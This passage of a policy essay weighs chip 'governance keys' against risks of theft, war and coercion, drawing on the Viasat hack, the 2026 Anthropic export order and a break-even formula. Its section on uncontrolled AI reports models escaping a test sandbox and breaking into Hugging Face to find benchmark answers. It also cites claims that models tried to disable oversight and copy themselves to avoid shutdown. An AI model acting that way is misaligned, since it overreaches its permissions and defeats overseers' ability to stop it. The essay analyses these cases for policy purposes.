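Stricter export controls would add to this imbalance. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects that the United States will have six or seven times as much computing in 2027 as Chinese firms can use, or about twelve times as much with strict enforcement against smuggling and foreign rentals. The United States would then have a larger lead to protect, and China would depend less on chips that an American key could shut down.

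China would have trouble turning a short shutdown into a lasting lead. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for NVIDIA. The gap is probably wider in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature. China would gain most if the shutdown were permanent, or if China needed an advantage for only a few days.

### Attacks that are already possible

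A state that wants to stop a rival's AI chips can already attack their power supply, the systems that manage them, or the buildings that house them.

In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. A similar attack might not stop data centres, which usually have backup generators. A longer power cut would also affect homes and hospitals, which makes it a clumsy and provocative way to attack AI. But under Petrie's 2025 design, even a brief failure of the backup supply would erase the chips' allowances.

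An attack on the satellite company Viasat shows what an intruder can do with an ordinary management system. It took place on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how it worked:

1. The intruder entered through a wrongly configured device for remote connections.
2. It moved through the company's internal network to the part that operators used to run the satellite internet service.
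3. It sent genuine management commands to a large number of home modems at once.
4. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect.

Viasat says the attack took tens of thousands of modems offline but gives no exact number. Many dropped off within about 45 minutes. They included most of the active modems in Ukraine on the affected part of the network, and many more elsewhere in Europe. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* adds that the attack had effects well beyond internet customers. In Germany, 5,800 wind turbines lost their remote connection.

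Recovery took much longer than the attack. Viasat stabilised the network within several days, but many customers' modems still did not work. The company repaired some over the air and had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by 30 March, almost five weeks after the attack. A factory reset could restore the damaged modems, but Viasat found that sending new ones was often quicker. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, notes that critical infrastructure and humanitarian work had priority.

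Viasat's modems had no kill switch, but the intruder disabled them with ordinary maintenance commands. Someone with similar access to a cloud company could presumably do the same to its AI servers. The damage might be easier to repair, because technicians can reach thousands of servers in one building more quickly than modems in thousands of homes. Viasat's government customers were unaffected because the company managed their service separately, which supports the case for a separate military key.

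On 1 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Amazon confirmed the strikes and described structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

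Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that in September Amazon gave up on restoring several damaged sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, and was still working on two others. In March, Amazon had reported damage to only one site in Bahrain. The Revolutionary Guards claimed another strike there in July, which might explain the difference, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation from Amazon.

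Most of Amazon's customers in the Emirates recovered by moving their work to other regions, which was harder than they had planned for. Cloud companies divide each region into several separate sites so that one can take over if another fails, but the strikes disabled two of the three sites in the Emirates at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. A shutdown through a national governance key could disable the AI chips at all of a country's sites at once, leaving customers only chips abroad to move to.

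### What the key would add

A governance key would give an attacker a different mixture of strengths from the methods that already exist:

| Attack | Speed | Reach | Deniability | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on buildings | Minutes for each site | A few sites at a time | Low | Months, or never |
| Hacking the power supply | Minutes, unless generators take over | A region, including homes and hospitals | Fairly high | Usually hours or days |
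| Hacking a cloud company's management system | Minutes or hours | One company | Fairly high | Days or weeks |
| Blocking licences or erasing keys | As slow as the licences are long | All chips that depend on that authority | High at first | Days with good backups, but possibly never if the keys are gone |
| False stop order | Minutes | Every online chip that obeys the key | Moderate | Depends on the design |

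The key would add most to the number of chips an attacker could reach at once. Five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing. If a rival had an independent 10% chance of breaking into each company's management system, it would have only a 0.001% chance of getting into all five. In the earlier example, with the same risk for each key holder, it had a 0.9% chance of defeating a three-of-five quorum. A complete shutdown would still be unlikely, but hundreds of times more likely than without the key. The real difference is probably smaller, because the five companies share some suppliers and software.

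A key would add little speed to an attack. A false stop order could work within minutes, but the commands that disabled Viasat's modems were nearly as fast. If licences lasted for weeks, erasing the licensing keys would be slower than either, and the victim might notice and restore a backup before most chips stopped.

An attacker could deny using the key more easily than firing a missile, though perhaps no more easily than other hacking. Missing licences could look like a technical fault for a while. A false stop order would be more suspicious, because only someone with access to the key could have signed it, but the signature would not show who had stolen it. The United States, the European Union and Britain did not publicly blame Russia for the Viasat attack until 10 May, more than ten weeks afterwards, and a short military operation could be over in that time.

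Whether the damage can be undone depends mostly on choices that designers make before any attack. A stop order that a later order can cancel would do far less lasting harm than the strikes on Amazon's buildings, but erasing the only keys to chips with a wired-in public key could do far more. If a firmware system had month-long licences and tested backups, an attacker would gain little by erasing keys, though these measures would not stop a false "off" order if the chips accepted one.

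## Whether a government could use the key to coerce others

A state that can stop another country's chips might never need to, because the threat alone could win concessions. The government that rightfully holds a governance key could make that threat openly. A government that had stolen the key would find it harder, because revealing stolen access usually gives the victim a chance to close it.

### What a coercive threat needs

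Coercion can aim to make someone act (compellence) or to stop someone from acting (deterrence). *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that both depend on the target believing that the coercer will punish defiance but not compliance. The target must also know what the coercer wants. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, illustrates the need for assurance with an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which a victim has no reason to obey a gunman who will shoot no matter what the victim does.

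A simple formula shows how much the assurance matters. Let H be the harm a country would suffer if it lost its chips, and D the cost of giving in. The country thinks the coercer will cut off its chips with probability p if it refuses, and with probability a even if it complies. Refusing then has an expected cost of p × H, and complying costs D + a × H. Giving in is the better choice when:

D < (p − a) × H

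Suppose H is 100 and p is 80%. If a is 10%, the coercer could extract concessions worth up to 70. If a is 50%, the limit falls to 30. If the coercer's promises are worthless, a equals p and the coercer can extract nothing.

Cebul and colleagues argue that the credibility of a coercer's assurances depends on its power and its reputation for restraint. Greater power makes threats more believable but can make assurances less believable, because a very powerful state can easily make new demands after the target complies. A government with complete control over another country's chips would face an extreme form of this problem.

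### The rightful holder

A government that issues operating licences would not have to prove that it could refuse them, because everyone would know how the system worked. It could state its demand publicly, and the expiry date of the current licences would be the deadline. If the target complied, the government could sign new licences the same day.

The target might still doubt that the government would refuse the licences, because a refusal would anger other customers and might stop data centres that the government's own companies run abroad. The target might also doubt the government's promise, because the government could make a new demand when the next licences fell due. A signatory to a shared system could extract concessions in much the same way by withholding its signature, but a single government with its own key would not need anyone else to agree to the arrangement.

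### The thief

A thief might hide software in a licensing authority to erase its keys on command. Threatening to use it would run into the cyber commitment problem, because a believable threat would tell the owner where to look. War on the Rocks' *Swaggering in Cyberspace* describes this as the conventional wisdom about cyber coercion, but disputes it. The thief also could not make a demand without admitting the break-in.

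A copied disablement key is more useful for making threats if its owner cannot cancel it, because the thief can demonstrate it on one chip and still use it on others. But the thief could not prove that it had deleted every copy, so the victim would remain vulnerable after giving in. The victim might therefore prefer to disconnect its data centres or replace the chips.

Ransom could work better. Suppose a thief copied a licensing key and then destroyed every copy the owner had. If the matching public key were part of the chips' wiring, only the thief could issue licences. It could offer to return the key in exchange for concessions, much as criminals sell victims the key to their encrypted files. The owner could check the returned key by licensing a single chip. Even if the thief kept a copy, it could not stop the chips again without destroying the owner's copies a second time. The difficult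 part would be finding every backup to destroy.

| Coercer | Is the threat believable? | Can it make an open demand? | Is the promise to stop believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government that can refuse licences | Yes, though a refusal would also hurt the government | Yes | Partly, because it could make new demands later |
| Thief with hidden software that can erase keys | Hard to prove without losing access | Only by admitting the break-in | Hardly matters, because the owner would try to remove the software |
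| Thief with a disablement key that the owner cannot cancel | Yes, after a demonstration | Only by admitting the theft | No, because the thief could keep a copy |
| Thief with the only surviving licensing key | Yes, because licences are already running out | Only by admitting the theft | Fairly, if the thief hands the key back |

The rightful holder therefore has the best chance of using a key to coerce others. Most of the remaining evidence is about governments that already control technology other countries need.

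### Control over shared networks

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains where that control comes from. International networks for money and information tend to form around a few hubs, because each new user gains by joining the service that others already use. A state with authority over a hub can gain power by watching what passes through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, or by shutting others out, which it calls the chokepoint effect.

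To coerce others through a hub on its territory, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, with the internet. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT to gather information and to cut off other countries. On the internet, the United States could collect a great deal of information, but it had no domestic institution that could order companies to cut other states off.

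A licensing authority would let its government gather information from licence applications and deny others the use of AI chips by refusing licences. It would also be the kind of institution that Farrell and Newman found missing in the case of the internet.

In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman applies their theory to AI chips. The United States dominates the design of these chips, though it does not manufacture most of them, and a feature that NVIDIA adds to a design ends up in data centres all over the world. Kellerman expects American leverage to fade if China develops good alternatives.

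### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government caused a worldwide shutdown of two AI models by ordering the American company Anthropic to deny them to foreigners. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the company's statement of 12 June give this sequence:

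1. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own employees.
2. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.
3. On 26 June, the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
4. On 30 June, the government lifted the order. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

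The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it now needs an export licence, without consulting the public first. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis uncertain. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet it applied the order to foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether a foreigner who sends a question to a model on an American server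 has received an export, because the user never sees the model's code or internal numbers. The technology company Legion sued over the order after its Canadian staff lost access, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

A refusal to sell chips would have a stronger legal basis, since American export rules clearly cover advanced chips and Rozenshtein notes that the department has used the same kind of letter to block sales to China. It is less certain whether those rules would let the government withhold licences from chips it had already allowed a company to export, and Congress might have to grant that power.

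Allied politicians reacted angrily. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes several who described AI as infrastructure that a foreign power could now shut off. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, pointed to the consequences for defence. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) said that the long-feared kill switch had become real.

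Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disputes the view in *The Anthropic episode* that the cutoff of Anthropic's models was a kill switch aimed at Europe. The US government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, and Americans lost access too. He thinks officials singled out foreigners because export law was the strongest tool they could use immediately, and it gave them no obvious power over Americans' use at home.

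Christakis is more convincing about the government's purpose. Washington made no public demand of any foreign government, so none of them could have ended the shutdown by giving in. But the critics are right that Washington could cut off its allies overnight. Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, calls access to American AI a foreign policy lever that Washington can pull without anyone else's consent.

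The government did put pressure on Anthropic itself. In the letter that ended the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed commitments by the company to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for new models, and report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the controls. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the American law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal. In the formula, a was well above zero.

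A licensing key would be more precise than the June order. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, but an authority that knew where each chip was registered could refuse licences to one country only. The pressure might also last longer. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order's reversal showed how hard it was to sustain while similar models were available elsewhere. A country that lost most of its AI chips would have far more trouble replacing them than it would replacing a model.

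### Chipmaking machines, fighter jets and the H20

The Dutch company ASML reportedly has something closer to an actual kill switch. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, wrote in May 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading AI chips, relies on these machines.

ASML's power to shut down its machines in Taiwan meets the requirements of coercion fairly well when used to deter an invasion. China knows what it must not do, and it has little reason to fear a shutdown if it stays out, because ASML would be ruining one of its own largest customers without gaining anything. The threat may still be too small to deter a government that wants Taiwan for political reasons, since it might accept the loss of the island's chip factories. An intruder who gained ASML's access could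 also stop the machines without an invasion, although AI chips already in data centres would keep working.

The United States has a slow form of leverage over allies that fly its F-35 fighter jet, although it apparently has no key to disable the aircraft. Rumours spread in early 2025 that it could switch the jets off remotely. Kellerman says that there is no such switch, but quotes a *Wired* article in which a former American defence official told Farrell and Newman that the United States controls the software updates, maintenance and intelligence that the aircraft needs. An ally that lost this support could still take off, but its aircraft would become less effective over time.

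China acted on a similar suspicion about chips. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for location tracking on exported chips. NVIDIA denied the allegation, and the regulator published no technical evidence for it. In the following weeks, news organisations reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

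The Chinese government may have been genuinely worried, but it also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and the summons came about two weeks after Washington had agreed to let H20 sales resume. It did not need proof of a kill switch to steer buyers elsewhere, but a published governance key would give it a much better argument for doing so.

### What fear does before anyone makes a threat

Countries may try to escape a chokepoint before anyone uses it against them. Farrell and Newman cite historical research on the years before the First World War, when Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables and planned to use its position against enemies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication.

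If buyers of AI chips reacted in the same way, a key could lose its power quickly. Suppose all of a country's chips were governed, its computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, and it kept its old chips:

| Share of new computing power from governed chips | Governed share after one year | Governed share after two years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 70% | 58% |
| None | 40% | 16% |

A smaller governed share reduces H, the harm a refusal could do. If a complete shutdown would do 100 units of harm to the country, and p − a is 70 percentage points, the coercer could at first extract concessions worth up to 70 units. Once only 40% of the country's computing power was governed, the limit would fall to about 28 units, assuming the harm shrank in proportion. It could fall further if the country moved its most important work to ungoverned chips.

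The key would also become less useful for safety, because the buyers with the strongest reasons to stop buying the chips would include rival states and anyone planning a project that the authority would forbid. The remaining buyers would mostly be friendly countries with ordinary uses for the chips. A government might then be able to use the key to threaten its allies but no longer to control the projects it feared.

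The clearest case of buyers switching suppliers is China, where they have been moving from NVIDIA's chips to Huawei's. This shift is weak evidence that fear of a kill switch drives buyers away, because American export controls limited what NVIDIA could sell and China was promoting its own suppliers.

European governments have begun to reduce their dependence on American technology, but mostly in software and cloud services. Nolan reports that the European Parliament replaced Google with a French search engine, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands have moved some public bodies off Microsoft's products. In early June 2026, before the order to Anthropic, the European Commission proposed a package of laws to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Under the proposal, only about 10% of cloud contracts would have a strong requirement for European control, and the rest would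 stay open to all suppliers.

A European data centre may also run on American chips, so switching from an American cloud company to a European one might not reduce the share of governed chips. The French council warns that keeping computing on French soil would not prevent a cut-off of American services. Europe can't easily make its own replacement chips. The EU wants 20% of the world's chip manufacturing by 2030, but Kellerman cites estimates that it will reach only 11.7%. Huawei makes too few chips to be much of an alternative.

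Buyers may also accept a risk of coercion when the product is good enough. In October 2025 Denmark announced that it would buy 16 more F-35s, even though President Trump had demanded that it give up Greenland. The Danish air force already flew the aircraft, so changing supplier would have been expensive. Data centre operators whose software is written for NVIDIA's chips have a similar reason to keep buying them.

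Over the next few years, China seems likely to make a large move away from governed chips, but American allies seem unlikely to do so. That could change if other suppliers caught up, or if a government used the key to make threats.

### Whether rules could limit a power that already exists

Supporters of a governance key can reply that dependence on American suppliers already makes coercion possible. In 2020 the United States disrupted Huawei's chip supply by threatening to cut off Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers from American software and equipment. The French council gives two examples from ordinary software. In October 2019 Adobe moved to end its services in Venezuela because of American sanctions, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has lost access to American digital services since the United States sanctioned him.

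On this view, a key under agreed rules might make American power more predictable. A treaty could list the only grounds for refusing a licence and provide for notice and an appeal. It could also require quorum signing, with the buyer's government among the key holders, so that Washington alone could not stop a country's chips. Anthropic wanted similar protection after the June order. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

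Such rules would restrain the United States only if they replaced its existing powers. If it signed the treaty but could still block new sales, software updates and cloud services, the key would give it one more way to apply pressure.

The key would add more pressure on foreign companies that own their chips than on those that rent computing. An American cloud provider can already cut off a foreign customer overnight, so a key would change little there. A company that has bought its own chips can keep running them even if the United States blocks further sales. Licensing would take away that independence unless the buyer's own government held the key, but letting that government hold it would weaken control over dangerous AI.

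## Weighing the danger against the safety value

A government might accept the risks of theft, war and coercion if a governance key made an AI catastrophe much less likely. Supporters want a key that can disable smuggled or stolen chips, block training that breaks an international agreement, and shut down an AI system that has escaped its developers' control. There is good evidence that some of these problems are real, but much less that a key would solve them in time.

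### Smuggled and stolen chips

Smuggling is the best documented of these problems. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that smuggled chips provide about 16% of the AI computing available to China. Those chips have no licence check, so a governance key could not affect them, but it could make later generations of chips much less useful to smugglers.

The authority would still have to find out which chips were missing. A front company could buy chips, send them abroad and keep requesting licences as though the chips had never left. Aarne and Petrie accept that refusing a licence works only after someone learns of the diversion, so a licensing key would probably need location checks as well. They also describe a chip that runs only near a trusted landmark. If diverted, such a chip would stop without any investigation, but an intruder could shut down lawful data centres by disabling the landmarks.

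The safety benefit of reducing smuggling is harder to estimate. A smuggled chip might be used to train a dangerous AI system or to run a video recommendation service. There is no public evidence that a smuggled chip has contributed to a large-scale disaster, so estimates of the benefit depend mostly on forecasts of what the chips' owners would do with more computing power.

### Training that breaks an agreement

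The great powers have not agreed on limits for AI training, so there are no violations to study. The closest evidence is about how easily a developer could hide one. Ansari cites a RAND calculation for BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. In theory, its developers could have stayed below a reporting threshold by splitting the work into 58 runs of 10^22 operations each and spreading them among cloud companies. Startups have also trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, on machines on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the leading models.

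A licensing key works better than a limit on how many chips can communicate when training is spread across many sites, because every chip needs a licence wherever it is. But the authority would have to notice that thousands of scattered chips belonged to one project, and the chips could not reliably detect the project's purpose. As Aarne and Petrie point out, a model that searches for software flaws is useful both for repairing them and for exploiting them.

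A key would also be more effective at preventing someone from training a large model than from modifying one later. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model through further training, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the model originally. Someone who had stolen a model could therefore try to remove its safeguards with a fairly small number of ungoverned chips.

### AI systems out of their developers' control

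In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the models were looking for the answers to a benchmark. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the test measured models' hacking skills by prompting them to attempt advanced attacks.

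The incident is strong evidence that a developer can fail to contain its own models. It is weaker evidence that a model would resist being switched off, because the two models were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down.

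A chip key would probably have added little in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face announced the break-in the week before OpenAI's disclosure. An authority that did not know whose models were responsible would not have known which chips to stop, and once OpenAI knew, it could presumably stop the models itself.

The key would be more valuable if an AI system copied itself onto chips that its developer did not control, or interfered with the developer's shutdown commands. Licences would expire even if the system blocked every outside message, but perhaps too late. If the expiry dates of 30-day licences were evenly spread, half the chips would still be running 15 days after the authority stopped renewing licences. A disablement key could work within minutes, but the system might block the order. With either key, the authority might have to stop many chips in lawful use to be sure of stopping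 the right ones. Some copies could also survive on consumer chips, such as those in gaming computers, which Aarne and Petrie expect governments to exempt.

### A state that resists openly

A state that intended to reject limits on AI could prepare by stockpiling older chips or making its own without a licence check. Aarne and Petrie think a state with its own chip factories could leave an agreement only gradually this way, so others would have time to react.

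China already has domestic chips equivalent to about 900,000 H100s. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives the example of a leading developer that trained a model on more than 100,000 H100s. If every foreign-designed chip available to China stopped working, China would still have about nine times that computing power. The real margin is smaller, because many companies share the domestic chips and the largest training runs have probably grown since 2025.

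Removing the licence check from imported chips would be slow. Ansari judges that a state's laboratories could edit the circuits of individual chips, but that editing thousands would be economically implausible. A state that could interfere with design or manufacture would do better to plant a hidden weakness in a whole production run.

Against open resistance, a key is more likely to delay a dangerous project than to end it. The delay might still be very valuable if other governments used it to negotiate or prepare defences.

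### A break-even condition

The arguments for and against a key can be put into one condition. The key is worth having if:

b × H > q × u × D + e × W

The symbols mean:

- b is the amount by which the key reduces the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe.
- H is the cost of that catastrophe.
- q is the chance that a rival has working access to the key in a given year.
- u is the chance that a rival with access uses it to shut down chips that year.
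- D is the damage the shutdown does.
- e is the amount by which the key increases the yearly chance of a great-power war.
- W is the cost of that war.

The condition leaves out the cost of building the system and the harm from coercion, both of which would count against the key.

Two illustrative cases give opposite answers. In both, a war costs as much as an AI catastrophe and 1,000 times as much as a shutdown:

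| Quantity | High-benefit case | High-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| q | 5% | 5% |
| u | 10% | 10% |
| e | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| H and W | 10,000 each | 10,000 each |
| D | 10 | 10 |
| Expected benefit, b × H | 10 | 1 |
| Expected shutdown damage, q × u × D | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected cost of war, e × W | 2 | 5 |
| Is the key worth having? | Yes, by 7.95 | No, by 4.05 |

Shutdown damage hardly affects either result. When H and W are equal, dividing the condition by H gives:

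b > e + q × u × (D ÷ H)

With these numbers, the last term is 0.0005%, a fortieth of the smaller value of e, so the answer depends almost entirely on whether b is larger than e.

In the high-benefit case, shutdown damage, D, would have to exceed 1,600, or 160 times the assumed value, to reverse the result. A ten-day interruption would be very unlikely to do that much harm, but the permanent loss of most of a country's AI chips might, especially if the loss decided the outcome of a war.

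Protecting the key still matters when D is small, because a rival's access to it is one possible cause of war. If it were the only one, e would equal q multiplied by the chance that such access leads to war. In the high-risk case, that chance would be 1%, and halving q would halve e to 0.025%, which is still larger than b. Better security also cannot remove the risk that a government mistakes an ordinary fault for sabotage.

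Nobody has measured b or e. The value of b depends on how likely a catastrophe is and what share of catastrophes the key would prevent. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 0.5%, the key would have to prevent a fifth of catastrophes in the high-benefit case and a fiftieth in the high-risk case. Experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, and we have no experience from which to estimate the share. For e, the wargames are worrying and the record of real cyberattacks is reassuring, but neither involved AI chips. The value of e could be negative if a key calmed a state that would otherwise attack for fear of falling behind.

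### Four arrangements compared

The same condition can be used to compare the main ways of arranging control:

| Arrangement | Reduction in AI risk (b) | Chance of a hostile shutdown (q × u) | Damage (D) | Added risk of war (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worldwide key | Large if all major states accept it | Every major intelligence service would want the key, but many would also depend on it | Up to all governed chips | Probably the largest |
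| National or batch keys | Smaller, because governments can license their own projects | More keys to steal, each worth less | One country or batch | Moderate, since a great power's key is still a major target |
| Mutual veto | Large, if the veto covers the most dangerous projects | A rival needs no theft, because it can refuse to sign | All the signatories' governed chips | Could be negative or large |
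| Verification only | Depends on penalties outside the chip | Almost none, though a rival could forge reports | Almost none | Small, perhaps negative |

A worldwide key looks best for safety only if states agree to it. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement because it creates "a single point of geopolitical leverage". The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and is a common model for AI treaties, works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off their reactors. If rivals refused to use governed chips, b would be much smaller.

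Under a mutual veto, q is effectively 100% because each rival holds the power openly. The expected damage then depends on how likely a rival is to refuse to sign (u) and how long the refusal lasts.

A key can also pass the break-even condition without being the best choice. Suppose H and W are equal and shutdown damage is negligible. A key that lowers the annual risk of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points and raises the annual risk of war by 0.03 points has a net benefit of 0.03 points. Verification alone would be better if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.04 points without making war more likely. Supporters of a key therefore have to show that the power to stop chips prevents enough additional catastrophes to justify the additional danger.

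The case for that extra power is strongest where verification is not backed by a penalty. Aarne and Petrie point out that the people most likely to misuse AI are the least likely to respond to sanctions.

### Orders to AI developers

A government could also order a developer to stop a dangerous model. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create that power in American law. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to slow them, cut off their users or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

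In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post that month, wants to pass it before the current Congress ends in January.

The bill would cover a model only if its training took more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices and it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Incidents that could lead to an order include unintended behaviour that kills ten or more people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. They also include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction and a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a risky action the developer did not intend. Companies would have 15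 days to report an incident.

A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A model that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be a serious threat to a smaller developer but less of one to the largest.

The bill has a large gap because it excludes incidents during structured testing. As Tom's Hardware notes, a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in would therefore apparently not trigger the emergency power. Yet *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a statement from Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to that incident. The revenue test could also exclude a model before it has earned anything, when its developer knows least about it.

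Other proposals are no further along. In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to speed up a bill requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism in advanced models, but the attempt failed, according to Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, so the Senate did not vote the bill down. The bill would have companies, rather than the government, decide when to use the mechanism. A separate Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

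If governments order developers to shut down models, each company's shutdown controls become a target. This gives an intruder little new to attack, because companies already need such controls for ordinary business. Anthropic used its own in June 2026 to switch off two models worldwide. An intruder who took over one company's controls could stop that company's models, but other work on the same type of chip would continue. A forged government order would achieve little if company lawyers could check it by telephone.

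Ordering a developer to shut down a model fails when the developer cannot or will not obey. An American order cannot bind a Chinese company or stop a stolen model running on someone else's machines. A model that had gained control of its developer's software might also disable the shutdown command. A control outside the developer's hands would add the most safety value in these cases.

### Data centres and export controls

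A data centre operator can suspend a customer's account, disconnect the network or cut the power. Cloud companies already make wide use of access controls, which Ansari rates as deployable now. They can also identify AI training from its power and network use. In one set of tests on cooperative systems, software did this with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

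Customers can move to a cloud company in a less strict country, and cloud companies have no control over machines that a developer owns. Satellites and infrared cameras may reveal a secret data centre by its heat, but if the host state refuses to close it, outsiders can only resort to sanctions, sabotage or force.

Relying on operators concentrates the danger in cloud companies' management systems, which are already targets. A circuit breaker that staff must open by hand is much safer from foreign hackers because no remote message can trigger it, but it is slower to use across a whole country and requires someone on site to cooperate.

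Export controls work earlier, by limiting who gets the chips. Ansari cites an assessment that American controls have been mostly successful, despite re-exports through third countries. Controls can also cover chipmaking machines, which few companies can build, but they can't quickly affect chips already delivered. Ansari also describes a mathematical model in which very strict controls encourage the rival to develop its own chips faster, while loose ones allow smuggling to continue.

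An ordinary export ban creates no key that an intruder could steal and use to stop chips a country is already using. A rival's spies would instead use forged paperwork and dishonest resellers to get chips, and try to steal chipmaking secrets, as they do now. The ban may also make Taiwan's chip factories more valuable in a conflict. It therefore shifts some of the danger to other targets.

None of these methods could replace a key in every situation. Combined with tracking under the proposed Chip Security Act, they would handle many cases in which the developer, the operator or the host government cooperates. A key would mainly be needed when none of them cooperates, which is also when the right chips would be hardest to find and reach. That makes b smaller than it would be if a key were the only way to stop dangerous AI.

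### Whether such uncertain numbers should decide

A critic could object that the break-even condition makes guesses look like measurements, because supporters can choose a high b and opponents a high e, and no experiment will soon show who is right. When the possible harm is enormous, even a tiny, made-up probability can seem to justify almost any policy.

A government cannot avoid the judgement by refusing to write it down. If it builds the key, it is betting that b is larger than e, and if it rejects the key on safety grounds, it is betting the opposite. It can decide without knowing which estimate is right. If the high-benefit and high-risk cases were the only possibilities, the key would be worth having whenever the government gave the high-benefit case more than about a 34% chance, since 4.05 ÷ (7.95 + 4.05) is about 0.34.

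The critic is right that this threshold is only as reliable as the two cases it is based on. Small changes to b or e would shift it a lot, so the decision should not rest on it alone. But the condition helps a government choose what to investigate. It would learn more from research on how often intrusions cause crises than from a better estimate of the cost of a ten-day shutdown.

Uncertainty is also a reason to keep options open, although people disagree about what that requires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends developing tools now that governments can later choose whether to use, because new hardware takes years to reach the market. Ansari adds that governments can impose such features only while a few companies make the best chips, which may not last. Governments that wait for better estimates could therefore lose the ability to impose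 them.

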